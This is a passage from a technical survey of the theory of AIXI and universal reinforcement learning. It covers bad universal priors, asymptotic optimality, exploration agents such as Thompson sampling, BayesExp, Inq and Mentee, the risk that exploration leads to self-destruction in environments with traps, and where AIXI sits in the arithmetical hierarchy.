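This version of the theorem describes a series of agents with increasingly long lifetimes, each of which plans over its own lifetime, while Hutter's version for discounted rewards describes a single agent that improves with age. For ergodic processes, his proof requires the effective horizon to grow without limit, as it does with weights of 1/t². Under geometric discounting the horizon stays the same, so long exploration always uses up a substantial share of the remaining value.

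Leike calls the discounted theorem a source of great confusion because the original statement doesn't make clear which histories it refers to. To conclude that the agent succeeds on its own history, one must show that the rival policies could approach the best possible value from that same history. In ergodic processes they can, because a rival can ignore the past and start exploring from wherever the agent is. In other environments, the agent's past actions may have made this impossible.

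The theorem's condition fails for AIXI because no policy is self-optimising for AIXI's whole class of environments. That class includes two computable environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action α brings a reward of 1 forever and action β a reward of 0 forever, while in the other the effects are swapped. Any policy that is certain to do well in one does badly in the other, and a policy that flips a coin falls short in both. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for agents that plan as AIXI does over a narrower class that meets the condition, but not for AIXI itself.

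### Deriving the agent from axioms

A different kind of argument concerns what any rational agent must be like. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) begin with a decision-maker who accepts or rejects contracts whose payments depend on uncertain events. They impose conditions on these choices and deduce that the decision-maker acts as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. They thus derive the probabilities from behaviour, unlike theories that directly set rules for degrees of belief.

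A bet on the weather shows how consistency in such choices leads to probabilities. Suppose someone accepts a contract that pays 3 if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry, which makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 1/4. They also accept a contract that costs 5 if it rains and pays 1 if it stays dry, which makes sense only if the probability is at most 1/6. Four contracts of the first type and three of the second together lose 3 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry.

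To rule out such losses, we can impose three requirements. Anyone who accepts two contracts must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either, anyone who rejects a contract must accept its reverse, and nobody may accept a contract that loses in every case. We can treat each contract as a point whose coordinates are its payments. The accepted contracts then lie on one side of a flat boundary through zero, and the slope of that boundary gives the probabilities. In the weather example, someone who is indifferent to the contract that pays 3 if it rains and costs 1 if it doesn't has an implied probability of rain of exactly 1/4.

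Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to countably many events and then to agents that choose actions in a countable class of environments, which may include all computable ones. An agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it maximised expected reward under a mixture of environments. This gives AIXI's general form but not its starting weights, because any other weights would also satisfy the conditions. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), by the same pair, considers how to get from this general form to AIXI itself. Solomonoff's prior can supply the weights, but only once someone has chosen a reference machine.

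The axioms don't justify the goal either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Sunehag and Hutter take the environment and the reward as given and ask which agents are rational. It instead starts from preferences over histories and works out when a reward can represent them.

### What the proofs assume

All the guarantees about the true environment require that environment to have positive weight in the mixture. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because for any predictor there is a deterministic binary sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so it gets every symbol wrong. For Solomonoff's predictor, such a sequence can't be computable, because the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence.

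Small departures from the assumption do little harm. Hutter shows that if the true process is outside the class but stays within a total relative entropy of c from some process inside it, the bound on prediction error rises by only c. Leike gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. Solomonoff's predictor still learns to predict the flips well, because its class contains coins with probabilities arbitrarily close to the true one. The assumption fails more seriously when the environment contains other agents as powerful as AIXI, because AIXI's class does not generally include their policies.

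The proofs also set no limit on computation. The bounds are in symbols, mistakes and steps of interaction, and the agent is assumed to finish all its calculations between one percept and the next. Even the size of the guarantee may be unknown, because it depends on K(μ), which is not computable. Anyone who has a 1,000-bit program for a process can be sure that the total expected squared error is at most about 693, but if a shorter program exists, they may never learn that the true limit is lower.

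## Counterexamples: bad priors and too little exploration

AIXI gives every computable environment some positive weight. This is enough to limit a predictor's total error, but not an agent's. The proofs of this all use the same method. A single counterexample disproves a guarantee that is meant to hold for every reference machine and every computable environment. To construct one, a theorist works out what the agent does in some ordinary environment, then changes that environment, or the weight of one hypothesis, only where the agent's own behaviour will never reveal the change.

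### A prior that punishes deviation

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any computable policy, provided that the policy earns some reward. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, which earns 0.3 per step. Working would earn 1 per step, but the agent doesn't know this. The construction and its effect are as follows:

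1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent does nothing. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 at every step, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Mix the two, with a weight of 0.8 on ν and 0.2 on ξ. The result is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least a fifth of its old weight.
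4. Compare the agent's options. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 under both parts. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most 0.2 overall. The agent does nothing.
5. Update on the next percept. Both parts gave it the same probability, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the agent faces the same comparison again.

After a million steps, the agent may predict the results of doing nothing almost perfectly, but it still believes with probability 0.8 that any other action would leave it with no future reward. It therefore forgoes 0.7 reward per step forever. This is consistent with the previous section's theorem about on-policy values, since the agent correctly expects to earn 0.3.

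In the general theorem, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ, and the agent follows the chosen policy as long as the policy's value under ξ exceeds ε. The example uses ε = 1/4. If the reward for doing nothing fell to 0.1, the agent would lose little by deviating and might do so. A single non-zero reward afterwards would reduce the weight of ν to zero.

Other Bayesian agents can have the same problem. Leike later adapted the proof to mixtures over other classes by pairing each environment with a copy that differs only in punishing deviations from a given policy, and giving the copy much more weight. With such a prior, a Bayesian agent can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, so an agent that is dogmatic about this policy does worse than one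 that guesses at random.

Leike and Hutter show that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones. They also construct a reference machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. With two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps, this machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at that step. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of percepts, and every policy is optimal.

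### Consequences for Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. They suppose that some rival does better than a policy π in one environment and at least as well in all others. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some environment replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

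The Legg–Hutter intelligence score distinguishes between policies, but AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. Suppose the test instead puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores below 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores above 0.999. The weights can also be chosen so that doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the top score.

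Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality properties over all computable environments are either trivial or subjective. They write that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of reference machine. The on-policy guarantee and the self-optimising theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes still hold.

### Natural machines, translation costs and more data

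One could object that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine is. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define one without choosing a starting point. He looked for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how long a program each needs to simulate the others, but no such distribution exists.

One could instead require short translations to and from some standard machine. This would exclude the machine that causes indifference over a long lifetime, because running ordinary programs on it takes m extra bits. It might not exclude a dogmatic machine, which needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run ordinary programs, or two or three bits in the example above. The translation in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but it can also be short because "do nothing"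 is a very short policy. The requirement also depends on which machine counts as standard.

Changing the universal machine changes program lengths only by a constant. This limits the harm to Solomonoff's predictor, because three extra bits allow at most three extra mistakes on a deterministic sequence. But the same three bits can reduce AIXI's reward by 0.7 per step forever, because they can determine whether it ever collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

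A third reply is to outweigh the prior with enough data, which works for some bad priors but not all. Genewein and colleagues propose something similar, training an approximate predictor on a lot of data first. Data collected while doing nothing leave the weight of ν unchanged, but data in which someone deviates and earns a reward refute ν immediately. Training can therefore correct a bad prior if it includes the right actions. It can't rule out an environment that behaves normally until step 10⁹ and punishes deviations only after that. The program for this environment is only slightly longer than that of ν, and no earlier data count against it. For any length of training, some reference machine gives such an environment enough weight to control the agent afterwards. This is a weak objection in practice, since nobody chooses a reference machine to defeat the training data, but it rules out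 a guarantee for all machines.

A result from September 2026 clarifies how the machine's influence on prediction changes with more data. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider independent samples from a process with unknown parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias. They construct a program that chooses the parameters at random, specifies them more and more finely as it runs, and prints samples. The probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under the corresponding Bayesian statistical model. For n samples, this leads to the bound

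−log M(data) ≤ loss of the best parameters + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant

where m, here, is a whole number that depends on the model. The learning coefficient λ is a geometric measure of the model's complexity, equal to half the number of parameters in regular cases. The length of the model's description affects only the constant, and so does the reference machine.

For a coin with an unknown bias, λ is 1/2, and after a million flips the term λ log n is about 10 bits, so a 100-bit interpreter would still matter more. For a regular model with 1,000 parameters and the same number of observations, the term is about 10,000 bits, and the interpreter hardly matters.

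However, the bound does not protect against the dogmatic prior. Troiani and Murfet consider only prediction and exclude environments that respond to actions. Moreover, an environment and its punishing copy give the same probability to everything an obedient agent sees. Any terms that grow with the data are therefore the same for both, leaving only the constant difference in their starting weights.

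### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

A Bayesian agent can also stop learning under a prior that predicts no punishment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes this precise with two standards, both based on the shortfall measured from the agent's current history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall so far goes to zero in every such environment. For example, an agent that pulls the worse of two levers only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps. It meets the weak standard but fails the strong one because the mistakes never stop.

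Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a static prior (one fixed at the start) can meet even this weak standard. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

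*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that the risky action always gives 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, .... It discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9.

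At step 0, the risky action already gives reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once and then staying with the better action is worth 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent must explore at some point.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that this action will ever give a reward is then 1/103. Another attempt is worth at most (102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent gets 0.5 per step from then on instead of 1. Each failure has made success less likely, while another attempt still means giving up the same amount of reward.

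### Limits on deterministic policies

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard for the class of all deterministic computable environments, with any computable discounting, however much it explores. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down", which give rewards of 1/2 and 0 in the first environment. With γ = 0.99, the proof considers runs of 29 downs.

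If the policy never stops making such runs, its value at the start of each one is at least 1/8 below the best possible, so it fails in this environment. If it makes no such run after some step T, we can define a second environment that is identical up to step T. After T, the 29th down in a row gives reward 1, and so does every later down. The policy never discovers this, so its value is at most 1/2, while playing only down has value at least 3/4. From step T onwards, the policy's value is therefore at least 1/4 below the best possible, so it does not come close to optimal.

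The proof relies on the policy being deterministic. Such a policy has only one possible history in the first environment, so there is a definite step T to write into the second environment's program.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy meets the weak standard. An environment can run the policy to predict its next action and give reward only for a different action.

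Whether an agent can meet the weak standard also depends on discounting. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no deterministic policy meets the standard, even an uncomputable one. In the proof, an environment can require the agent to explore from step t to step 2t before it gives the higher reward. An agent that keeps checking for this reward explores for a fixed share of its life. A growing horizon helps in ergodic processes, but over all computable environments it also gives the agent more possibilities to check.

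### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Asymptotic optimality is possible for agents that explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent, which acts as if the true environment were the first environment consistent with its history in a fixed list. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. Under geometric discounting, it is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, although it explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps.

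Thompson sampling explores without random actions. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior above, one draw in five gives an environment without the threat of hell, so the agent will eventually test whether the threat is real, which AIXI never does.

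*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that a Thompson sampling agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean. The weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If the agent draws an environment whose best policy would earn more there than any policy can earn in the true one, following that policy exposes the error.

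Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward because the agent acts as if each environment it samples were certain to be the true one. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one known lever gives a reward slightly below 1, another lever in an unknown position gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates for the best lever and the known lever gives 0.999. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known lever and loses about 1 in total, while the Thompson agent searches for the best lever and loses about 500.

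Thompson sampling also fails to meet the strong standard. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where the agent keeps checking a detour that takes two unrewarded steps. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it stays with its sampled policy. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. They left open whether the agent meets the weak standard. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly asymptotically optimal, although Leike and colleagues proved only convergence in mean.

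*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) defines an optimistic agent, which picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those it has not yet ruled out. It follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment. If none ever does, the agent receives the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the best policy for the true environment could earn.

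For a finite class of deterministic environments, this agent eventually acts optimally at every step. The theorem also bounds the number of steps at which it does badly. With 100 environments and γ = 0.99, its value is more than 0.01 below the best possible in at most about 46,000 steps, or roughly one effective horizon for each environment. If the environments involve chance, the agent discards any that assigns the history less than z times the highest probability assigned by any environment. With 100 environments and z = 0.001, it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best value with probability at least 0.9.

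Optimism doesn't extend directly to all computable environments. Whatever has happened so far, some computable environment is consistent with it and gives a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onward, whichever action the agent takes. An optimistic agent would therefore always expect the same reward from every action, so optimism would give it no basis for choosing between them.

### Exploring to gain information

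BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced, separates exploration from the pursuit of reward. The agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring for one effective horizon, measured by how far its weights would move. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for that horizon. Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

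In the dogmatic example, the agent can expect to gain up to 0.72 bits of information by finding out whether the threat is real. This gain doesn't shrink while the agent obeys, so the threshold eventually falls below it and BayesExp disobeys. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, and exploration becomes rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

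Exploring in fixed bursts keeps an agent from meeting the strong standard, because its value drops whenever a long burst begins. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid this with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq may take the next action of an expedition that starts now or could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. The probability of doing so is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

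Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. Each step of a two-step expedition has probability at most 1/12, so Inq completes it by this route with probability at most 1/144. For three steps, the maximum is about 1 in 47,000. These probabilities are small, but they stay positive as long as there is something to learn, so Inq can't ignore a valuable expedition forever.

Inq's total probability of exploring goes to zero, and its predictions become accurate even for actions it rarely takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments if its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The theorem of Lattimore and Hutter doesn't rule this out, because Inq explores at random. An agent can keep exploring forever even as its probability of exploring goes to zero. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t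 at step t does so about 14 times on average in its first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in this class, but they have no proof. Inq is uncomputable over all computable environments, but they tested an approximate version on grids where one cell dispenses rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and on a 20 × 20 grid it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling.

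### Traps and recoverability

All these standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, not from the start. If an agent destroys itself at the first step and gets a reward of 0 forever, its shortfall is zero from then on, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal. The same is true of an agent in any trap where all actions are equally bad.

Regret, a stricter measure, is the total reward the agent loses compared with the policy that would have earned the most from the start. In an environment with traps, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one early mistake may reduce the reward at every later step.

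Leike and colleagues rule this out with a recoverability assumption. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's expected value after the switch approaches that of an agent that acted optimally all along. If the discounting is also well behaved, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age, then average regret per step goes to zero for every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling.

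Recoverability is a strong assumption under geometric discounting. The horizon stays constant, so the environment must allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t instead. With these weights and a margin of 1%, the horizon grows from about 940 steps at step 10,000 to about 9,200 at step one million. Under such discounting, recoverability holds in every finite-state partially observable process where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

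### The price of trying everything

Without recoverability, the exploration that asymptotic optimality requires is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1.

The proof starts from a lemma that such an agent must try every computable policy infinitely often, for any given number of steps, from every recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often. Suppose the agent follows one of these policies for ten steps from such a situation only seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never makes that attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the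 second environment it would miss the full reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

Suppose that some policy has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent follows it from a situation that keeps recurring. The agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunity disappears, so that it can no longer recognise any situation where it has a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. It would not be a serious loss for a chess program, but an agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself can do very little.

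The theorem holds for every event that the agent could bring about, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the environment contains a heaven.

AIXI can avoid this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though this meant he could never settle the question.

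Orseau's result shows that an agent that stops exploring may miss a better way of acting, while the theorem on destroyed explorers shows that one that never stops will eventually try whatever can destroy it. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity hides this problem, since an algorithm that relies on being able to recover from every mistake may fail catastrophically in an environment where it can't.

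Mentee, the agent they propose, gives up asymptotic optimality. It takes the Bayes-optimal action when it exploits and defers to a mentor when it explores. The probability that it defers rises with the expected information gain. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives positive weight to the mentor's policy, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

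The designer has to trust the mentor not to do anything disastrous, and the theorem guarantees only that Mentee will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor always does nothing and earns 0.3 per step, the guarantee for Mentee is also only 0.3 per step.

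## Proofs of how uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI, BayesExp and Inq all plan with the universal mixture, whose exact probabilities no program can compute. They could still serve as ideals to approximate, because some uncomputable quantities are much closer to computable than others. A program can at least approach Kolmogorov complexity, for example. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) worked out how far AIXI is from being computable. They argue that a theory of ideal agents is useless if an ordinary computer can't approximate the agent, so they require any ideal to be at least limit computable. Whether AIXI meets this requirement depends on how it handles actions of exactly equal value and futures in which no more percepts arrive.

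### The arithmetical hierarchy

A program halts if there is a number k such that it stops within k steps. A computer can check any single k, so if the program halts, running it will eventually show that it does. If it doesn't halt, the run goes on forever without settling whether it halts. Questions of this form, with one "there is" in front of something a computer can check, make up the class Σ₁. Their opposites, such as whether a program runs forever, have one "for every" instead and make up the class Π₁.

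Whether a program prints infinitely many symbols is a harder question. The answer is yes if for every n there is a k such that the program has printed n symbols by step k. Running the program can't settle this, since a program that has printed a million symbols may never print another, and one that has printed nothing for years may start again. The question has two alternating quantifiers and starts with "for every", which puts it in Π₂. The opposite question, whether the program prints only finitely many symbols, is in Σ₂. Each further alternation adds a level, and these classes together form the arithmetical hierarchy.

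The class Δₙ contains the questions that belong to both Σₙ and Πₙ. For a question in Δ₁, one finite search can confirm a yes and another can confirm a no. A computer can run both searches side by side until one succeeds, so Δ₁ contains exactly the questions that a computer can decide.

Another way to describe the levels is by halting oracles, imaginary devices that answer at once whether any given program halts. A machine with a halting oracle can decide every question in Δ₂, but not whether a program prints infinitely many symbols. It can check whether the program ever prints a first symbol, a second, a third and so on, but if every answer is yes, the checking never ends. Deciding this takes a stronger oracle that also answers whether machines with the ordinary oracle halt. That stronger oracle is enough to decide everything in Δ₃, and Δ₄ takes an oracle one level stronger again.

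An ordinary computer can still give provisional answers to questions in Δ₂. Asked whether a program halts, it can answer "no" while the program is running and switch to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and ends up right, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. Above Δ₂, even this approach fails without an oracle.

For numbers such as probabilities and values, the three lowest classes are as follows:

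- A **computable** number is like π. One can ask for a thousand correct digits and get them.
- A **lower semicomputable** number is like the final price in an auction with no closing time. The highest bid so far only ever goes up, but a higher one may always come.
- A **limit computable** number is like the estimated arrival time of a delayed train. The estimate can move in either direction, and although it does settle, nothing marks the moment when it has.

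### Solomonoff's prior

A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p finishes printing x. M(x) is therefore lower semicomputable, and so is the universal mixture over environments, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates.

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is a ratio of two such numbers, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both rise as the search continues. Suppose the search first finds a 3-bit program that prints x and then 1. Both estimates are 1/8, so the ratio is 1. Next it finds a 2-bit program that prints x and then 0, which raises the estimate of M(x) to 3/8 and lowers the ratio to 1/3. Another 3-bit program that prints x and then 1 raises the ratio to 1/2. Because the ratio can move both ways, it is only limit computable. Solomonoff's rescaled predictions, which add up to 1, are limit computable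 too.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no lower computability class is sufficient. If M were computable, for instance, a program could output the sequence that Solomonoff's predictor always gets wrong, but no computable sequence has this property.

Leike and Hutter also examined a simplification that leaves out all programs that eventually stop printing. The resulting measure mixture has no missing probability after rescaling by a constant, but deciding whether a program belongs in it requires knowing whether the program prints infinitely many symbols. They constructed a reference machine on which the measure mixture is not even limit computable, which makes it harder to compute than the mixture that includes the programs that stop printing. On this machine, a certain string and its mirror image have equal probability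 unless one particular program prints forever, so anyone who could approximate the two probabilities could answer a Π₂ question.

### Classes for agents

The results for agents come from the same 2017 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2018. Each entry in the table is an upper bound on how hard the task is.

| Quantity or policy | Exact | Within a margin ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| M(x), the prior probability of a string | lower semicomputable | – |
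| M(x1)/M(x), the probability used in prediction | limit computable | – |
| Best policy in a known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive value | Δ₃ | limit computable |
| AIXI with discounting, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

The third row assumes that the environment never stops producing percepts and that the discount weights are computable. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε can then ignore everything beyond the horizon for a margin of ε/2. This leaves a finite expectimax search with computable probabilities, which a computer can finish in principle.

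AIXI's original equation uses a finite lifetime instead of discounting. For any single lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table that some program contains, so the policy is trivially computable. Leike and Hutter therefore consider a program that receives the lifetime as an input. The exactly optimal policy is then in Δ₃ and an ε-optimal one is limit computable, whichever definition of value the agent uses.

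### An environment that simulates the agent

Upper bounds alone leave open the possibility that AIXI is easier than the table suggests. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not computable, whatever the reference machine. Their argument assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's action after every history. Then an environment μ can run this program to predict the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent deviates.
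2. μ is itself computable, so it has positive weight in AIXI's mixture. If its shortest program has 500 bits, that weight is 2^(−500).
3. In μ, AIXI always acts as predicted and earns nothing. By the theorem of on-policy value convergence, its estimate of its own future reward goes to 0 and eventually falls below 2^(−500).
4. μ gave every percept so far a probability of 1, so its weight has not fallen. Deviating now would have a value of 1 in μ, and therefore a value of at least 2^(−500) in the mixture.
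5. AIXI picks the action with the highest value in the mixture, so its estimate can't be below 2^(−500). This contradicts step 3.

Lattimore and Hutter used a similar environment to show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. A computable agent can fail in such an environment and continue to receive no reward. AIXI would eventually value deviating from its usual behaviour more highly than continuing it, so it couldn't fail this way and therefore can't be computable.

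The theorem is consistent with the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a computable policy such as doing nothing. The agent follows that policy only while it expects enough reward from doing so. In μ it receives none, so it eventually deviates from the policy.

The contradiction depends on exact optimality. An agent allowed to fall 0.01 short of the optimum could ignore a possible gain of 2^(−500). But for some reference machines, even an agent with a fairly wide margin is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture with a weight of 1/2 on a special environment and 1/8 on an ordinary universal mixture. The observations spell out a number n, and the agent then chooses between two actions. In the special environment, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if program number n halts, and no further percept if it doesn't.

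If the program halts, β contributes at least 1/2 and α at most 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If it doesn't, α contributes at least 1/4 and β at most 1/8. The right action is ahead by at least 1/8 in both cases, so an agent with a margin of 1/9 has to choose β exactly when the program halts. Anyone with such an agent could use it as a halting oracle. The agent has to choose in a single step, while the environment may run program n for any length of time before producing the next percept.

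### Exact ties between actions

The choice between two actions of exactly equal value doesn't matter, but it is hard to recognise that they are equal. Suppose a computer estimates the value of each action more and more accurately. If the values are 0.6 and 0.59, the estimates will eventually separate. If both are 0.6, which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. In that case, a program that always recommends the action with the higher current estimate never settles on one, so it doesn't limit-compute a policy.

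This is why an exactly optimal policy can be one level higher than the values it depends on. Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem with a mixture of infinitely many environments, where environment i has weight 2^(−i−1). Action β gives a reward of 1 forever in every environment. Action α gives a reward of 1 forever in environment i if the i-th program on a list halts, and otherwise produces no further percept. The agent chooses α in a tie.

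If every program on the list halts, the two actions are tied and the agent chooses α. If only program 40 fails to halt, α is worse by 2^(−41), about 5 · 10⁻¹³, and the agent must choose β. Its choice therefore shows whether all of the infinitely many programs halt, which can be a question in Π₂. An agent with a margin of 0.01 may choose either action in both cases.

A margin also lets the program eventually stop changing its recommendation. It can keep its current recommendation until another action's estimate is ahead by more than a fixed amount. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch raises the true value of the recommended action by at least some minimum, so the program can switch only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter achieve the same thing by rounding values to a grid with steps of ε/2.

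The margin reduces the agent's value only slightly. It can shrink at any computable rate, for example to 2^(−t) at step t, while the policy stays limit computable. The agent's value then converges to the best value in its mixture.

### Conditioning on surviving forever

The original definition of AIXI for an infinite lifetime has a further problem, which a margin doesn't remove. It extends the finite-lifetime equation by letting the last step m go to infinity:

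iterative value = limit as m grows of the sum over eₜ…eₘ of ν(eₜ…eₘ) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) / Γₜ

The finite equation leaves out the rewards of any program that stops producing output before step m, so in the limit a reward counts only in futures that never end. This would make no difference if every environment went on forever.

The recursive value instead weights each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward:

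recursive value = sum over k ≥ t and over eₜ…eₖ of ν(eₜ…eₖ) · γₖrₖ / Γₜ

A one-step example shows how much this can matter. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives an arbitrarily small positive reward ε, then 0 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a tenth of the total weight. If ε is 0.001, the values are as follows:

| Action | Rewards | Iterative value | Recursive value |
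|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1, then the environment ends | 0 | 0.1 |
| β | 0.001, then 0 forever | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The iterative agent chooses β and gives up a reward of 1 for one of 0.001. It isn't maximising expected reward, so Leike and Hutter consider the recursive value arguably the correct definition.

The recursive value is also easier to compute. No reward is negative, so looking one step further ahead can only add to the sum before it is divided by the probability of the past. A program can therefore approach this sum from below and the value itself in the limit. The iterative total may fall as m grows, because a program that has given rewards for a million steps may stop producing output at the next one. Determining which rewards count therefore requires knowing which programs never stop producing output. This raises the agent's class by one level, just as excluding programs that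 stop producing output does for the measure mixture.

With both changes, the recursive value and a margin, AIXI becomes limit computable. The difficulty of the exact version is less clear. Leike and Hutter's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable. They prove this for the iterative version on at least one reference machine, even with a margin. For the recursive version, the tie construction proves it only for an agent that plans in one specially built environment. For AIXI itself, they prove only that it can solve the halting problem on some reference machine, which a limit-computable policy could also do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly states only that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ₃.

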